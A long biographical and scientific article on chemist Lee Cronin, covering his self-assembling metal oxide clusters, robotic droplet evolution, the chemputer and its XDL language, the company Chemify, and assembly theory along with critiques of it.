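# Lee Cronin: his chemistry, assembly theory and views on AI

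## Education, career and early work in inorganic chemistry

Leroy "Lee" Cronin (born 1 June 1973) is a British chemist and the Regius Professor of Chemistry at the University of Glasgow. Chemists know him for very large clusters of metal and oxygen atoms, and for the chemputer, a robot that carries out chemical syntheses written as code. He is developing the chemputer commercially through a company, Chemify. Astrobiologists, who study how life might arise on Earth or elsewhere, know him for assembly theory, which he developed with the physicist Sara Walker. Cronin wrote in *A new theory of matter may help explain life* that they developed it to close the gap between physics and biological evolution. People who follow arguments about artificial intelligence may know him only for saying that AI poses no existential risk.

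According to the Cronin Group's page about him, *Prof. Lee Cronin*, Cronin got his first computer and first chemistry set at the age of eight, and began then to think about programming chemistry and about "inorganic aliens". Childhood stories are often simplified in retelling, but these two interests account for most of his later work.

Cronin studied chemistry at the University of York, completing his first degree in 1994 and his doctorate, under Paul Walton, in 1997. He then worked with Neil Robertson at Edinburgh until 1999 and spent a year as a Humboldt fellow in Achim Müller's laboratory at Bielefeld, in Germany. Müller's group had discovered the giant molybdenum oxide wheels whose formation Cronin would later study. He became a lecturer at Birmingham in 2000 and moved to Glasgow in 2002, becoming a reader in 2005 and a professor in 2006. He took the Gardiner Chair of Chemistry in April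 2009 and the Regius Chair in 2013.

A Regius chair is a professorship that a monarch created, and the crown still approves each appointment to it (University of Glasgow, 2013). George III founded the Glasgow chair in 1817, and Cronin is its twelfth holder. The Queen appointed him by a warrant of 21 May 2013 (*Warrants Under the Royal Sign Manual*, The Gazette), after the chair had been vacant since September 2010. He was 39, and his research group had more than 50 members.

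Cronin's prizes reflect a shift in his interests from self-assembling molecules to digital chemistry. His 2007 Philip Leverhulme Prize, worth £70,000, recognised his work on self-assembly, according to the University of Glasgow's *Scientists 'photograph' nano-particle self-assembly* (2010). The Royal Society of Chemistry gave him its Corday–Morgan Prize in 2012 and, in 2015, a Tilden Prize, which is reserved for established scientists with outstanding contributions to chemical research. In 2018 he won the society's Interdisciplinary Prize for digital chemistry. He also holds the Royal Society of Edinburgh's BP/Hutton Prize for energy innovation, which *Professor Lee Cronin*, a profile by the British think tank These Islands, dates to 2013 and other sources date to 2015.

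The Herald (2022) reported that the Royal Society of Chemistry suspended Cronin's membership from 8 March to 7 June 2022 for breaching the parts of its code of conduct that require members to behave honourably and with integrity, respect others and limit their biases. The university said the suspension followed a full independent investigation of a third party's complaint. The society keeps the details of individual cases confidential.

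### Clusters that build themselves

A polyoxometalate is a molecule-sized cluster of metal and oxygen atoms that assembles itself in solution. To make one, a chemist can dissolve sodium molybdate, a simple salt of molybdenum, in water and add acid. The small molybdate units then link into larger and larger pieces, with neighbouring metal atoms sharing an oxygen atom. Molybdenum is unusually good at forming these clusters. London South Bank University's *Molybdenum blue as polyoxomolybdate nanostructures* lists some of the reasons: the links through oxygen are flexible, a molybdenum atom can bond to six or seven neighbouring atoms, and it gains and loses electrons easily.

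The product depends on the conditions. At a pH of 1.7, and with nothing else in the flask, the solution always produces a cluster with 36 molybdenum atoms, written {Mo36}. If the chemist adds a reducing agent, a substance that donates electrons, the liquid turns deep blue and much bigger clusters appear: a hollow ball of 132 molybdenum atoms, a wheel of 154 and a lemon-shaped cluster of 368. Liu, Diemann and colleagues (2003) point out in *Self-assembly in aqueous solution of wheel-shaped Mo-154 oxide clusters into vesicles* that these "molybdenum blue" solutions have been familiar for centuries. Müller's group showed in the 1990s that they contain wheels.

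Chemists did not know why the wheels form at all. The same small building blocks could in principle combine into thousands of structures of similar stability, yet chemists know fewer than ten classes of the large reduced clusters. Random assembly should produce a disordered mixture, so something had to be directing the process. But in the usual procedure all the ingredients go into one flask at once, and any intermediate stage disappears before anyone can observe it.

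Cronin's group, working with Müller, got around this by slowing the reaction down. In *Unveiling the Transient Template in the Self-Assembly of a Molecular Oxide Nanowheel*, Miras and colleagues (2010) pumped the ingredients continuously through a vessel so that they could adjust the acidity, the molybdate and the reducing agent while the reaction ran. When the flow rate was too low, oxygen reversed the reduction over a few days and the liquid went colourless. When it was too high, the liquid turned dark blue throughout. At intermediate rates, a gradient formed from blue to clear, and after two or three days the chemists could stop the flow and filter out crystals.

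X-ray analysis of the crystals showed a wheel of 150 molybdenum atoms, 3.6 nanometres across, with an {Mo36} cluster in the hole. Both are negatively charged and should repel each other, but positive sodium ions between them hold them together. The cluster fits closely in the elliptical hole, whose long axis is 1.44 times its short one, compared with a ratio of 1.42 for the cluster. The wheel held 20 extra electrons, rather than the 28 in a complete wheel of this family, because the group had used nitric acid, which supplies the acidity but also removes electrons.

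The chemists therefore replaced the nitric acid with hydrochloric acid, which let the wheel take up its last eight electrons. The added negative charge strengthened the repulsion, and the smaller cluster came out. Empty wheels and free {Mo36} then crystallised separately. From this evidence, the chemists proposed that {Mo36} forms first, the wheel grows around it, and the completed wheel expels it.

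They then added ready-made {Mo36} to the mixture from the start. Crystals began to appear within six to eight hours, and the reactor produced grams of wheels within a day. The ordinary one-flask method took three to five days from its first crystals to make as much. This is good support for the idea, but only the fast run used the added template and the flow reactor, so the figures cannot show how much of the speed came from the template. The crystals captured one stage of self-assembly, from which the group inferred the rest of the sequence, although the university announced that the process had been "photographed". Capturing that stage was still remarkable, and the expulsion experiment is hard to explain if the {Mo36} was in the hole by accident.

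### Looking for life in metal oxides

In Scientific American's *Molecular Wheels Need Hubs to Form*, Cronin compares the template to a seed crystal. The cluster comes out of the finished wheel intact and can start another, which makes it a catalyst. This connects the work to research on the origin of life. The copying machinery in a modern cell is far too complicated to have come together by chance, so many researchers suspect that an autocatalytic set came first. This is a simpler group of molecules that speed up one another's formation and so multiply together. The known laboratory examples used RNA or peptides, which are products of biology. If metal oxide clusters could form such a set, life's first steps might not have needed biological molecules.

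In *Spontaneous formation of autocatalytic sets with self-replicating inorganic metal oxide clusters*, Miras, Mathis and colleagues (2020) tested whether {Mo36} helps to make itself. They used a piston to drive molybdate and acid together into a small cell, then stopped the flow and tracked the formation of {Mo36} by the light it absorbed. The amount rose along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. A reaction sped up by its own product behaves like this, but so do some reactions with a slow step in the middle. Seeding gave stronger evidence, because the slow start disappeared when the chemists added finished {Mo36} at the outset. Oxalic and trimesic acid, which can hydrogen-bond to the cluster's parts, slowed the process.

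Cronin and his colleagues think that {Mo36} acts as a template for a six-atom unit, {Mo6}, and that these units then form more {Mo36}. The reaction is too fast to check this directly, so they simulated it. With every joining reaction set to the same speed, the simulation produced a little {Mo36} and no large clusters. When they made reactions on a template ten times faster, parts of the wheel formed but fell apart again. Wheels appeared only once they also favoured reactions whose products had few free bonding sites, as if a nearly complete structure pulled the missing pieces into its gaps. The finished model also predicted that the wheel and the 132-atom ball should coexist in a narrow range of conditions, and the chemists found that range when they varied the acidity. This is stronger evidence for the model than the simulated wheels, because the last assumption was added to produce them.

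The Keggin ion, a cluster in which twelve molybdenum atoms surround a phosphate, also formed along an S-shaped curve, and seeding again removed the lag. Adding the ion to a reduced mixture containing cerium produced a previously unreported ring of 124 molybdenum atoms with the Keggin ion at its centre. The first crystals appeared within 20 minutes, and no ring formed without the Keggin ion. This is a cleaner test of templating than the 2010 timing comparison, though on a different ring.

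Hordijk and Steel (2018), in *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization*, argue that autocatalytic sets are necessary but not sufficient for lifelike behaviour, which seems right here. Natural selection needs variations that are passed on, but {Mo36} makes more {Mo36}, and the reliability that made these clusters a puzzle leaves little room for a variant that copies itself with its difference intact. A later review, *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems*, is slightly more hopeful and notes that the system contains several kinds of cluster, "with implications for variation". But which of the large clusters appears depends mainly on the acid and the reducing agent, which are conditions in the flask and not traits a cluster can pass on. The clusters also have no boundary to keep one lineage apart from another.

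Cronin's group had already worked on the boundary, using related materials. In *Modular Redox-Active Inorganic Chemical Cells*, Cooper, Kitson and colleagues (2011) made small pouches that they named iCHELLs, short for inorganic chemical cells. They used a fine needle to inject a solution of a tungsten polyoxometalate into a droplet containing large, positively charged organic ions. In the needle, each polyoxometalate cluster is accompanied by small ions such as hydrogen ions. Where the two liquids meet, the clusters exchange these for the large organic ions, forming an insoluble material that immediately creates a skin around the injected liquid.

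Like a cell membrane, the skin repairs itself and is selective about what passes through. When it tears, the two liquids meet at the hole and form more skin. To test its selectivity, the group released ammonium ions of different sizes outside the pouch and watched for a solid to form inside, which showed that the ions had got through. The smallest passed quickly, middle-sized ones passed after a delay, and the largest did not pass at all. The chemists could also grow one pouch inside another. They put purple permanganate in the inner pouch and hydrogen peroxide outside the outer one. The purple faded within minutes, so the peroxide had crossed both membranes and reacted in the inner pouch.

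These cells did not grow, feed or reproduce, and they had nothing to inherit. The paper described getting iCHELLs to split into daughter cells as future work, and cells with lifelike properties as the "grand aim". Two years later, the university's announcement of Cronin's Regius appointment listed the creation of "life" from "self-replicating, evolving" iCHELLs among the applications of his research, although the 2011 experiments contained neither replication nor evolution. The group later took a step towards giving the cells an energy supply. In *Development of a Minimal Photosystem for Hydrogen Production in Inorganic Chemical Cells*, Nakanishi, Cooper and colleagues (2018) used light to drive electrons across the membrane, in imitation of photosynthesis.

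### Evolution with a robot's help

In 2014 the group turned to evolution, using oil droplets in a dish of water instead of metal oxides. The droplets consisted of octanol, pentanol, octanoic acid and diethyl phthalate, and the water contained a detergent-like substance. Such droplets move by themselves. *Adaptive artificial evolution of droplet protocells in a 3D-printed fluidic chemorobotic platform*, a follow-up from 2017, explains that the oils dissolve into the water slightly unevenly, which makes the surface tension higher on one side and pushes the droplet along. Changing the proportions of the oils changes the droplets' behaviour.

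A robot built from a cheap 3D printer mixed the oils, placed the droplets and filmed them. According to the University of Glasgow's *Chemists create 'artificial chemical evolution' for the first time* (2014), it first surveyed 225 different mixtures, and the researchers chose three behaviours to select for: dividing, moving and vibrating. The robot then laid out groups of identical droplets, and software scored each group on the chosen behaviour. The best recipes went into the next round with small random changes and with parts swapped between them, much as breeding mixes genes. After about 20 rounds, the droplets were markedly better at the selected behaviours. Diep's *Robotic Experiment Recreates Evolution In Oil And Water* describes the robot sucking up droplets that did not move enough.

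Cronin said at the time that no evolvable chemical system had existed outside biology before. In The Scientist's *Evolution in Oil Droplets* he said the work had shown that one can "evolve very simple chemistries with little information". This claim has some merit, because a droplet's recipe determines how the droplet behaves and so works as a kind of genotype. *Toward Experimental Evolution with Giant Vesicles*, a review of the wider field, also says that composition can carry information about traits without DNA.

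The trouble is that these droplets did not pass on their recipes when they divided, whereas a bacterium passes its genes to its daughters. Division only earned a droplet a score. A computer stored the recipes as lists of proportions, varied them, and selected among them by a rule the researchers had written. The robot's syringes then made the next generation. One could fairly call the experiment an automated search for good recipes, scored by testing real droplets. The group later described it more modestly than in its first announcement. In *The Evolution of Active Droplets in Chemorobotic Platforms*, Points, Grizou and colleagues (2017) call it the first robotically assisted evolution of a physicochemical system.

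The group also tested the effect of changing surroundings by printing obstacles into the dish and swapping them between generations. Droplets that had done well in one layout did worse in the next, but performance recovered over later generations. Recipes that had evolved through several layouts were not always good at the earlier ones. Letting the water's chemistry evolve along with the oils produced a new behaviour, swarming, in which many droplets move together.

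Without the robot, the droplets would have to make their own material and divide as a result. Points and colleagues took a first step towards this with two precursor molecules that join to form a detergent-like product, which helps more of them join. As the product builds up inside a chloroform droplet, the surface tension falls and the droplet splits. They still hoped to achieve repeated cycles of growth and division in which the droplets evolve over time without a robot.

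## The chemputer: running chemistry as code

The robot that bred oil droplets ran one kind of experiment, but Cronin's larger aim was a machine that could carry out any synthesis a chemist had written down. The first obstacle was the way chemists wrote their procedures.

A published synthesis is usually a paragraph of prose for other experts. It may give the amounts and temperatures but leave out how fast to add a liquid, or which layer to keep after shaking a mixture with water. Mehr, Craven and colleagues (2020), in *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution*, complain that such procedures are often incomplete and ambiguous. Two chemists may fill the gaps differently and get different results. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Chemistry is stuck in the dark ages* (2026), a synthesis that works in one laboratory often fails in another because the printed text lacks the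 timing and corrections that made it work.

Cronin's answer was to treat a synthesis as a program. He told Chemistry World that organic synthesis has only four common steps: reaction, workup, separation and purification. The workup stops the reaction and washes away leftover reagents. Separation isolates the product from the mixture, and purification removes the remaining impurities. Each step needs fairly standard equipment, such as a heated flask, a filter or an evaporator, and a machine can have a module for each.

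Pumps and valves connect the modules through a shared line of tubing. Given an instruction to move a liquid between two vessels, the software uses a map of the machine to work out which valves to open and which pumps to run. Cronin calls the machine a chemputer and the running of the code chemputation.

### Printed vessels and the first modular robot

In early versions, the group built much of the procedure into the shape of the vessel. In *Nature Chemistry* in 2012, Cronin and his colleagues described "reactionware", reaction vessels made on a cheap 3D printer, some with a catalyst or electrodes printed into them. They could change the outcome of a reaction by redesigning only the vessel. In *Science* in 2018, they described a printed cartridge whose linked chambers contained the whole route to baclofen, a muscle relaxant. The user performed only simple operations, but the cartridge made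 only baclofen. A robot the group built from a 3D printer in 2016 was similarly limited, because its software was hard-coded for ibuprofen.

The modular chemputer removed this limit. In *Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system* (2019), the group used one platform to make three drugs: diphenhydramine hydrochloride, a sedating antihistamine; rufinamide, for epilepsy; and sildenafil, sold as Viagra. The machine worked without human intervention, and its yields and purities were comparable to or better than those of manual work. However, chemists first had to translate each procedure into low-level machine instructions, which Mehr and colleagues later called laborious and error-prone.

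### From a paragraph to a product

The 2020 system was meant to remove that labour too. It is built around XDL, a language with 44 high-level steps, such as "add", "evaporate" and "separate", which refer to generic vessels rather than a particular robot's parts. A program called SynthReader translates published prose into XDL. It uses 16,582 text patterns to label the reagents, quantities and temperatures, identifies the actions, and adds details that the prose only implies, such as a solvent's boiling point. The chemist then checks the result in an editor that shows each step as an English sentence.

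Lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic, is a good example. The group took a two-step procedure from a journal for chemistry teachers and fed it to the software unchanged. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

```
Add       acetic acid and 2,6-dimethylaniline to reactor, stirring
Add       chloroacetyl chloride, then sodium acetate solution
Filter    keep the solid
Add       diethylamine and toluene
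Heat      to boiling
Separate  with dilute acid, keep the water layer
Add       sodium hydroxide solution
Filter    keep the solid
Dry       under vacuum
```

The XDL doesn't specify pumps or valves, so another program, the Chempiler, combines it with the map of a particular machine to produce low-level instructions. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, compares these instructions to machine code. "Separate", for example, becomes a series of pumping, stirring and draining operations. A conductivity sensor can find the boundary between the water and the toluene because the water layer conducts electricity much better. The software also adds steps that a chemist would not bother to write down, such as rinsing the shared tubing before the next liquid goes through.

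The chemputer made lidocaine with a yield of 53% of the maximum the starting materials could have produced. A chemist had to connect every bottle to the right place beforehand. The group made 12 compounds from published procedures this way. One was Dess–Martin periodinane, an oxidising agent that chemists have long found hard to make reproducibly. The machine made it in 52% yield, and the product worked when the group tested it on menthol. AlkylFluor, a reagent for adding fluorine to molecules, took five steps averaging 75% yield each, which gave 23% overall. This compounding of losses matters for Cronin's later claims.

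Mehr and colleagues caution against blindly trusting SynthReader's output. They tried it on 559 procedures from *Organic Syntheses*, and it failed outright on 36. About 60% of the other 523 needed only six basic hardware modules. This is encouraging, but the group did not run all those procedures, so the figure reflects the equipment they need, not how often they would work. *Organic Syntheses* is also a favourable sample, because a second laboratory repeats each procedure before the journal prints it.

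The group also ran XDL on a different robot to show that the language was not tied to the chemputer. They used it to make a polyoxometalate, the kind of cluster Cronin began his career working on. That robot could not heat or filter, so it could run only some of the procedures.

In 2022 the group published a database in *Science* with code for 100 molecules. The Cronin Group reports that chemists downloaded more than 50 of the entries and ran them successfully on modular chemputers. The original aim was a procedure that works again when someone else runs it, so these runs come closer to achieving it than any single synthesis does. The best test is whether the code works in other people's laboratories. *Chemputer and chemputation* (Cronin, Pagel and Sharma, 2026) reports that at least 12 platforms have run XDL, some of them belonging to collaborators.

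Large language models have since replaced hand-written patterns for reading published procedures. Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin (2026), in *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, describe AI agents that find a procedure in a long document, translate it into XDL, simulate it and then run it on a robot. If the agents prove reliable, they could check more published syntheses than any human team would attempt.

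The chemputer has also begun to contribute to drug research. Badmos, Pirvan and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical programming of kinase inhibitors in a modular chemputer-based system*, used it to make a set of related compounds and tested them on fruit flies with the genetic profile of a patient's colorectal tumour. One compound strongly improved the flies' survival. A result in flies is still a long way from a medicine, but the chemists used each round of tests to guide what they made next, and automation should help most with this kind of quick repetition.

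### Is the chemputer universal?

Cronin often calls the chemputer universal, by analogy with computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a long tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. Such machines can carry out any calculation that a person can set out as exact steps. A language or device that can imitate all of them is called Turing complete. Ordinary computers are Turing complete except that their memory is finite.

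Gahler, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, showed that XDL can have this property too. XDL had lacked a general "if", so they added a command that measures something, such as the colour of a mixture, and stores the answer as true or false for later steps to depend on. They then built a Turing machine out of vials. Eight vials served as the tape, with orange liquid for 1 and an empty vial for 0. Another eight marked the position of the head, and two more recorded the machine's internal state. A camera read the colours and pumps changed them. The device wrote six 1s in a row on an empty tape, and in another run it added 5 and 3.

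This is a charming demonstration, and the proof behind it seems sound. But the vials held coloured liquids standing for symbols, and the calculation did not depend on making any new molecule. The proof shows that XDL can express any procedure, as can the Python on the laboratory's computer. Gahler and colleagues conclude that the chemputer can make any molecule with a known synthesis, if it has sufficient hardware. That conclusion depends mostly on the hardware and very little on Turing completeness.

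Cronin's own argument is more ambitious because it covers molecules nobody has made yet. It starts from four basic operations: adding matter, removing matter, adding energy and removing energy. Distillation, for instance, involves heating a liquid, drawing off the vapour, cooling it and collecting the result. The vessels correspond to the tape in a Turing machine.

The argument then works by induction. The chemputer can make the simplest compounds from the elements or from simple precursors. Suppose it can make every compound that takes *k* steps. A compound that takes *k* + 1 steps is one reaction away from a precursor that takes *k*. The machine makes the precursor, runs the reaction and corrects any errors. It can therefore make compounds of any finite complexity.

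Cronin and colleagues assume that a route exists to every target, but a chemist who cannot make a molecule is usually missing a reaction needed for that route. They also define the target compounds as molecules that are "accessible by chemputation", so the claim that chemputation can reach them all is close to true by definition. A Turing machine's rules fix what happens when its head writes a 1, but no list of basic operations determines what happens when a machine heats two substances together. The result depends on the substances, and often the only way to find it is by experiment.

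The claim has become more qualified over time. In the first version of *The Chemputer and Chemputation* (2024), Cronin announced a "rigorous proof" that the machine could make any stable molecule that can be isolated. He also said it had conditional logic, although Gahler and colleagues explain that XDL had no general if-then instruction as of 2024. A 2025 revision by Cronin, Pagel and Sharma made the result depend on keeping errors below a threshold set by the molecule's complexity. The 2026 paper says the machine can do this "in principle".

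The threshold comes from a short formula. If each step fails with probability ε and a molecule needs *a* steps, the fraction of perfect copies is (1 − ε)^*a*. To finish with φ perfect copies, enough for an instrument to detect, the machine must start with at least

N = φ / (1 − ε)^*a*

With an error rate ε of 5%, fewer than 40% of the copies are perfect after 20 steps. The exponent *a* is the molecule's assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it when every part already made can be reused. Cronin and colleagues say this is not the number of steps in a laboratory synthesis, where chemists often buy large pieces ready-made. If so, ε is not the failure rate of any actual reaction, and it is hard to see how a chemist would measure it. The standard for success is also very low, because a machine only has to make enough molecules to detect. That takes between a million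 and a hundred million, whereas a milligram of a typical drug contains about a billion billion, so a machine could meet this definition of universality without ever making a usable dose.

As evidence that the scheme fits real chemistry, the 2026 paper analyses 117 routes that the group's machines had run. The routes took from about 5.5 to more than 62 hours, at temperatures from −45 °C to 140 °C, and the amount of code grew roughly in proportion to the number of reactions. This range is impressive for one system, but it cannot support a claim about all molecules, because the sample consists of popular reactions that the group had already automated.

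In practice, the chemputer's limits are mostly those of any laboratory. Someone has to obtain the reagents and load them. New kinds of chemistry tend to need new modules. For example, the machine in *Universal peptide synthesis via solid-phase methods fused with chemputation* has one filter vessel for growing the peptide chain and another, with its own chiller, for precipitating the product. Purification also depends on equipment, so a machine without a chromatography column cannot run chromatography.

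Error correction is the least developed part. The 2026 paper describes much of it as something that sensors and machine learning will do in the future. A system from 2024 already does some of this. The Cronin Group reports that the system used cheap sensors to adjust reactions as they ran, which improved the yields of two known types of reaction. It is much harder to recover when the ninth step of a new synthesis gives an unknown product.

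Cronin also thinks, more modestly, that the machine could perform 95% of organic synthesis with the right components, according to the Foresight Institute's *The First Programmable Turing Complete Chemical Computer*. This seems a better claim than universality because someone could test it by picking published syntheses at random and counting how many the machine completes.

### Chemify

Cronin founded Chemify to turn this work into a business. The company dates its founding to 2022, when it spun out of the University of Glasgow, but Business Quarter's *Chemify secures £89.9m Glasgow expansion* (2026) gives 2019. Mehr and colleagues listed Cronin as the founder of Chemify Ltd in 2020, so the company was probably registered before the spin-out.

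Chemify raised $43 million (about £33 million) in 2023, helped by earlier public funding. The University of Glasgow's *Pilot Innovation Accelerator programme reaches half-way mark* records £7.5 million from a government innovation scheme, followed by £28 million from private investors. In June 2025 the company opened its first "Chemifarm", an automated laboratory in the Maryhill district of Glasgow. Invest Glasgow's *Chemify Launches New, World-leading 'Chemputation' Facility* (2025) gives the project's cost as £12 million. Ranger (2026), in *Building a bridge to digital chemistry*, reports that Chemify raised over $50 million more in October 2025, and that in December the Gates Foundation gave it $1.6 million to continue looking for tuberculosis drugs.

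A much larger expansion followed in September 2026. Chemify is to spend £67.9 million of its own money and £22 million in public grants on a new headquarters and more automated manufacturing in Glasgow. According to Business Quarter, Chemify's Scottish workforce is expected to grow from 152 to around 450 over three years.

The scientific results are harder to judge than the funding. Cronin told Ranger that Chemify works with eight of the twenty largest pharmaceutical companies, and that he can draw a molecule in the software, press a button and have the machine make it, in amounts from milligrams to grams. He gave no success rate. In a press release, Chemify (2026) said that three papers from that spring, on universality, on reading the literature and on the cancer compounds, validated chemputation as a "new paradigm". Cronin is an author of all three. They are good evidence that the approach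 works in his university laboratory, but they do not report how well the company makes its customers' molecules.

### Preventing misuse

A machine that makes chemicals on command could also make harmful ones. In the main papers on the chemputer, safety mostly means avoiding accidents. Mehr and colleagues simulate a program before running it, and Gahler and colleagues expect fewer dangerous failures from machines that respond to their sensors. The practical limitations that Cronin and his co-authors discuss in 2026 are all technical and do not include deliberate misuse.

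The design leaves room for safeguards. An XDL program lists its reagents and operations before it runs, so the software could block forbidden substances or run only programs that a trusted body had approved. Chemify's customers can also order a molecule without having the machine, which lets the company refuse the order.

These controls would bind only people who use the official software or buy from the company. The group has published the source code for XDL and SynthReader, and Gahler and colleagues say that part numbers and detailed building instructions for the hardware are readily available. Other chemists can therefore check and repeat the work, which was the purpose of the project, but someone could also build a chemputer without the safeguards. Restrictions on who can buy dangerous starting materials would still apply, since the machine needs reagents.

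## Assembly theory: measuring the history of an object

If something in one of Cronin's flasks came to life, it is not obvious how he would know. Astrobiologists have the same difficulty with other planets, where life may not use DNA, proteins or any other chemistry familiar from Earth. *A probabilistic framework for identifying biosignatures using Pathway Complexity* (Marshall, Murray and Cronin, 2017) mentions crystals found in a Martian meteorite. A 2002 paper called them "a robust biosignature", meaning a reliable sign of life, but other researchers later proposed ways they could have formed without life.

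Cronin asks how hard an object would be to make by chance, whatever it is made of, and how many copies of it exist. In *The Physics of Causation*, Cronin and Walker (2026) give the example of Taxol, a cancer drug from the bark of the Pacific yew. A Taxol molecule has 113 atoms, and there are perhaps 10^100 possible molecules of roughly that size or smaller. Yet a gram of bark contains about 10^16 identical copies. Chance might produce one complicated molecule, but it is hard to see how it could produce so many copies of the same one.

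### The assembly index and copy number

The 2017 paper called its measure "pathway complexity". Its three authors all worked at Glasgow. Sara Walker of Arizona State University was not one of them, although she and Cronin had published together on the origin of life the year before. She first appears in 2021 on *Publications*, the Glasgow group's list of its papers on the theory. The basic measure and the laboratory work therefore came from Glasgow, while Walker is an author of most of the papers that develop the theory's mathematics and physics, though the author lists don't establish who had which idea.

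Pathway complexity is now called the assembly index, the same count of joining steps that appears in Cronin's formula for the chemputer's errors. The word ABRACADABRA, with single letters as the parts, has an index of seven. Joining A to B, then adding R and another A, makes ABRA in three steps. Adding C, A and D takes three more. Because ABRA has already been made, a second copy can be added to the end in one step. Building the word letter by letter would take ten steps.

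Marshall and colleagues tried the measure on four strings of 60 letters, for which the highest possible value is 59. The word "redrum" repeated ten times scored 9, a passage from *Green Eggs and Ham* scored 25, and a passage from *Dracula* scored 53. Random letters scored higher than all three, at 57, which is a problem if the aim is to find life.

The theory deals with this by also counting copies. A random process can easily produce one complicated string, but it is very unlikely to produce that string again. The copy number is how many identical examples of an object are found. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, combine the two numbers in one equation:

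A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N_T

*A* is the "assembly" of a whole sample. The sum runs over every distinct kind of object in it, *aᵢ* is the assembly index of kind *i*, *nᵢ* is its copy number, *N_T* is the total number of objects, and *e* is about 2.718. Suppose a sample of ten objects contains five copies of one kind with an index of 7 and five copies of another with an index of 2. The first kind contributes e^7 × 4/10, or about 439, and the second about 3. An object with only one copy contributes nothing, however complex it is.

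The assembly index has much more influence than the copy number because the number of possible objects grows at least exponentially with the number of joining steps, so a complex object has far more possible alternatives than a simple one.

For molecules, the joining steps are chemical bonds. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) gives an index of 7 for asparagine and 12 for tryptophan, both amino acids found in proteins, and 21 for ATP, which carries energy in cells. The calculation takes into account the number of bonds each atom can form, but not temperature, yield or any other practical difficulty of chemistry.

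### Whisky, mud and a meteorite

A mass spectrometer can break up a molecule and weigh the fragments. A molecule with many different parts should give many different fragments, each appearing as a peak, while a repetitive molecule should give few. In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (2021), Marshall, Mathis and colleagues checked this on more than 100 known molecules. The number of peaks and the calculated assembly index had a correlation of 0.89, so they could estimate the index of an unknown molecule by counting its peaks.

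They also modelled how likely a molecule was to form by chance, allowing some reactions to be up to ten thousand times more likely than others. At an assembly index between 15 and 20, the chance fell to about one in 10^23, or roughly one molecule per mole, which is too little for any instrument to detect.

The group then analysed real mixtures, breaking up the 15 most abundant ions in each. The living or biologically made samples included *E. coli*, yeast, seawater, home-brewed beer and Scotch whisky. The non-living ones included granite, limestone and the products of electric sparks in a simulated early atmosphere. The analysts did not know the identity of some samples, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite, mud from a bay, and biological material, some about 30,000 years old and some about 14 million years old.

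Only samples with a biological source gave values above about 15. The method recognised the 14-million-year-old material but missed the bay mud and some of the whisky. The chemists accept such misses, reasonably enough, since living things make plenty of simple molecules too. (They also write that the system avoids false negatives, which is presumably a slip for false positives.)

False positives matter more, because a space agency would not want to announce alien life and then withdraw the claim. The evidence that the method avoids them is encouraging but thin. The meteorite was the only blind sample named in the paper that had no biological source, and the threshold of 15 came partly from the same samples the group used to support it. The threshold needed to be tested on many new non-living mixtures.

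Many proposed space missions will carry simpler instruments, which do not isolate a molecule before breaking it up, so the earlier method would not work on their data. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a machine-learning model to estimate the index from the spectra these instruments produce. They used a public database of 32,603 molecules, 70% for training and the rest for testing.

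The model's average squared relative error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the best simple formula. An error of 0.04 means the prediction is typically off by about 20%, or three steps for a molecule with an index of 15. On molecules from another database, the error was 0.07. Instrument settings also affected accuracy, and the error nearly doubled when the group trained a model on simulated high-energy spectra and tested it on low-energy ones.

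This is useful engineering, but an error of three steps is large when the decision depends on which side of 15 a molecule falls. The model tended to underestimate complex molecules, which should mean fewer false alarms but more missed life. Rutter and colleagues took the threshold from the 2021 work and tested no new living or non-living samples. They compared natural products with a general database of about 100 million compounds and found that the natural products had *lower* indices for their size. However, the general database contains many synthetic drugs, which are also products of life under the theory.

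### Is a high index a sign of life?

Cronin and his colleagues make claims about these numbers that vary widely in strength. The most modest is that finding many copies of an object with a high assembly index is a usable sign of life.

Hector Zenil, a computer scientist at King's College London, thinks the theory has reinvented file compression. A program that makes ZIP files also looks for repeated pieces, to avoid storing them twice. According to his group's own summary, *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.874 between the index and LZW, a common compression method. Compression also separated organic from inorganic compounds in mass spectrometry data at least as well as the index did. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues, 2024)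 argues that Cronin's results come entirely from the length of the molecules, and that the index converges on Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, as strings get longer.

Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025) reply for Cronin's side with counterexamples in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*. The strings "zbzbzc" and "zzzbbc" contain the same letters in the same numbers, so they have the same Shannon entropy, but their assembly indices are 4 and 5. A string of 1,024 identical letters has an index of only 10, because each step can double it, while LZW needs about 45 steps. When the group shuffled a 16-letter string 10,000 times, keeping its length constant, the correlation between the assembly index and LZW was only 0.25.

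The assembly index is therefore a different quantity from LZW compression or Shannon entropy, and results for very long strings matter little for a molecule with a few dozen bonds. However, Kempes and colleagues acknowledge that the index may be equivalent to some slower, optimal kind of compression.

But Zenil's group has a point that a different measure is not necessarily a better one. Kempes and colleagues object that a compressed length depends on how someone writes the molecule down, whereas the index is a property of the molecule itself. However, the index also depends on a choice of basic parts. And in the 2021 experiment, the chemists calculated each index from the number of peaks with a linear equation. A threshold of 15 is therefore equivalent to a threshold number of peaks, and the chemists could have sorted the samples in exactly the same way without assembly theory. The theory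 gives a reason to expect the pattern, which is valuable, but the experiment does not show that this reason is the right one.

The complaint about length applies less strongly to that experiment because the chemists looked mainly at ions within a limited range of masses, which reduces but does not eliminate the effect of size.

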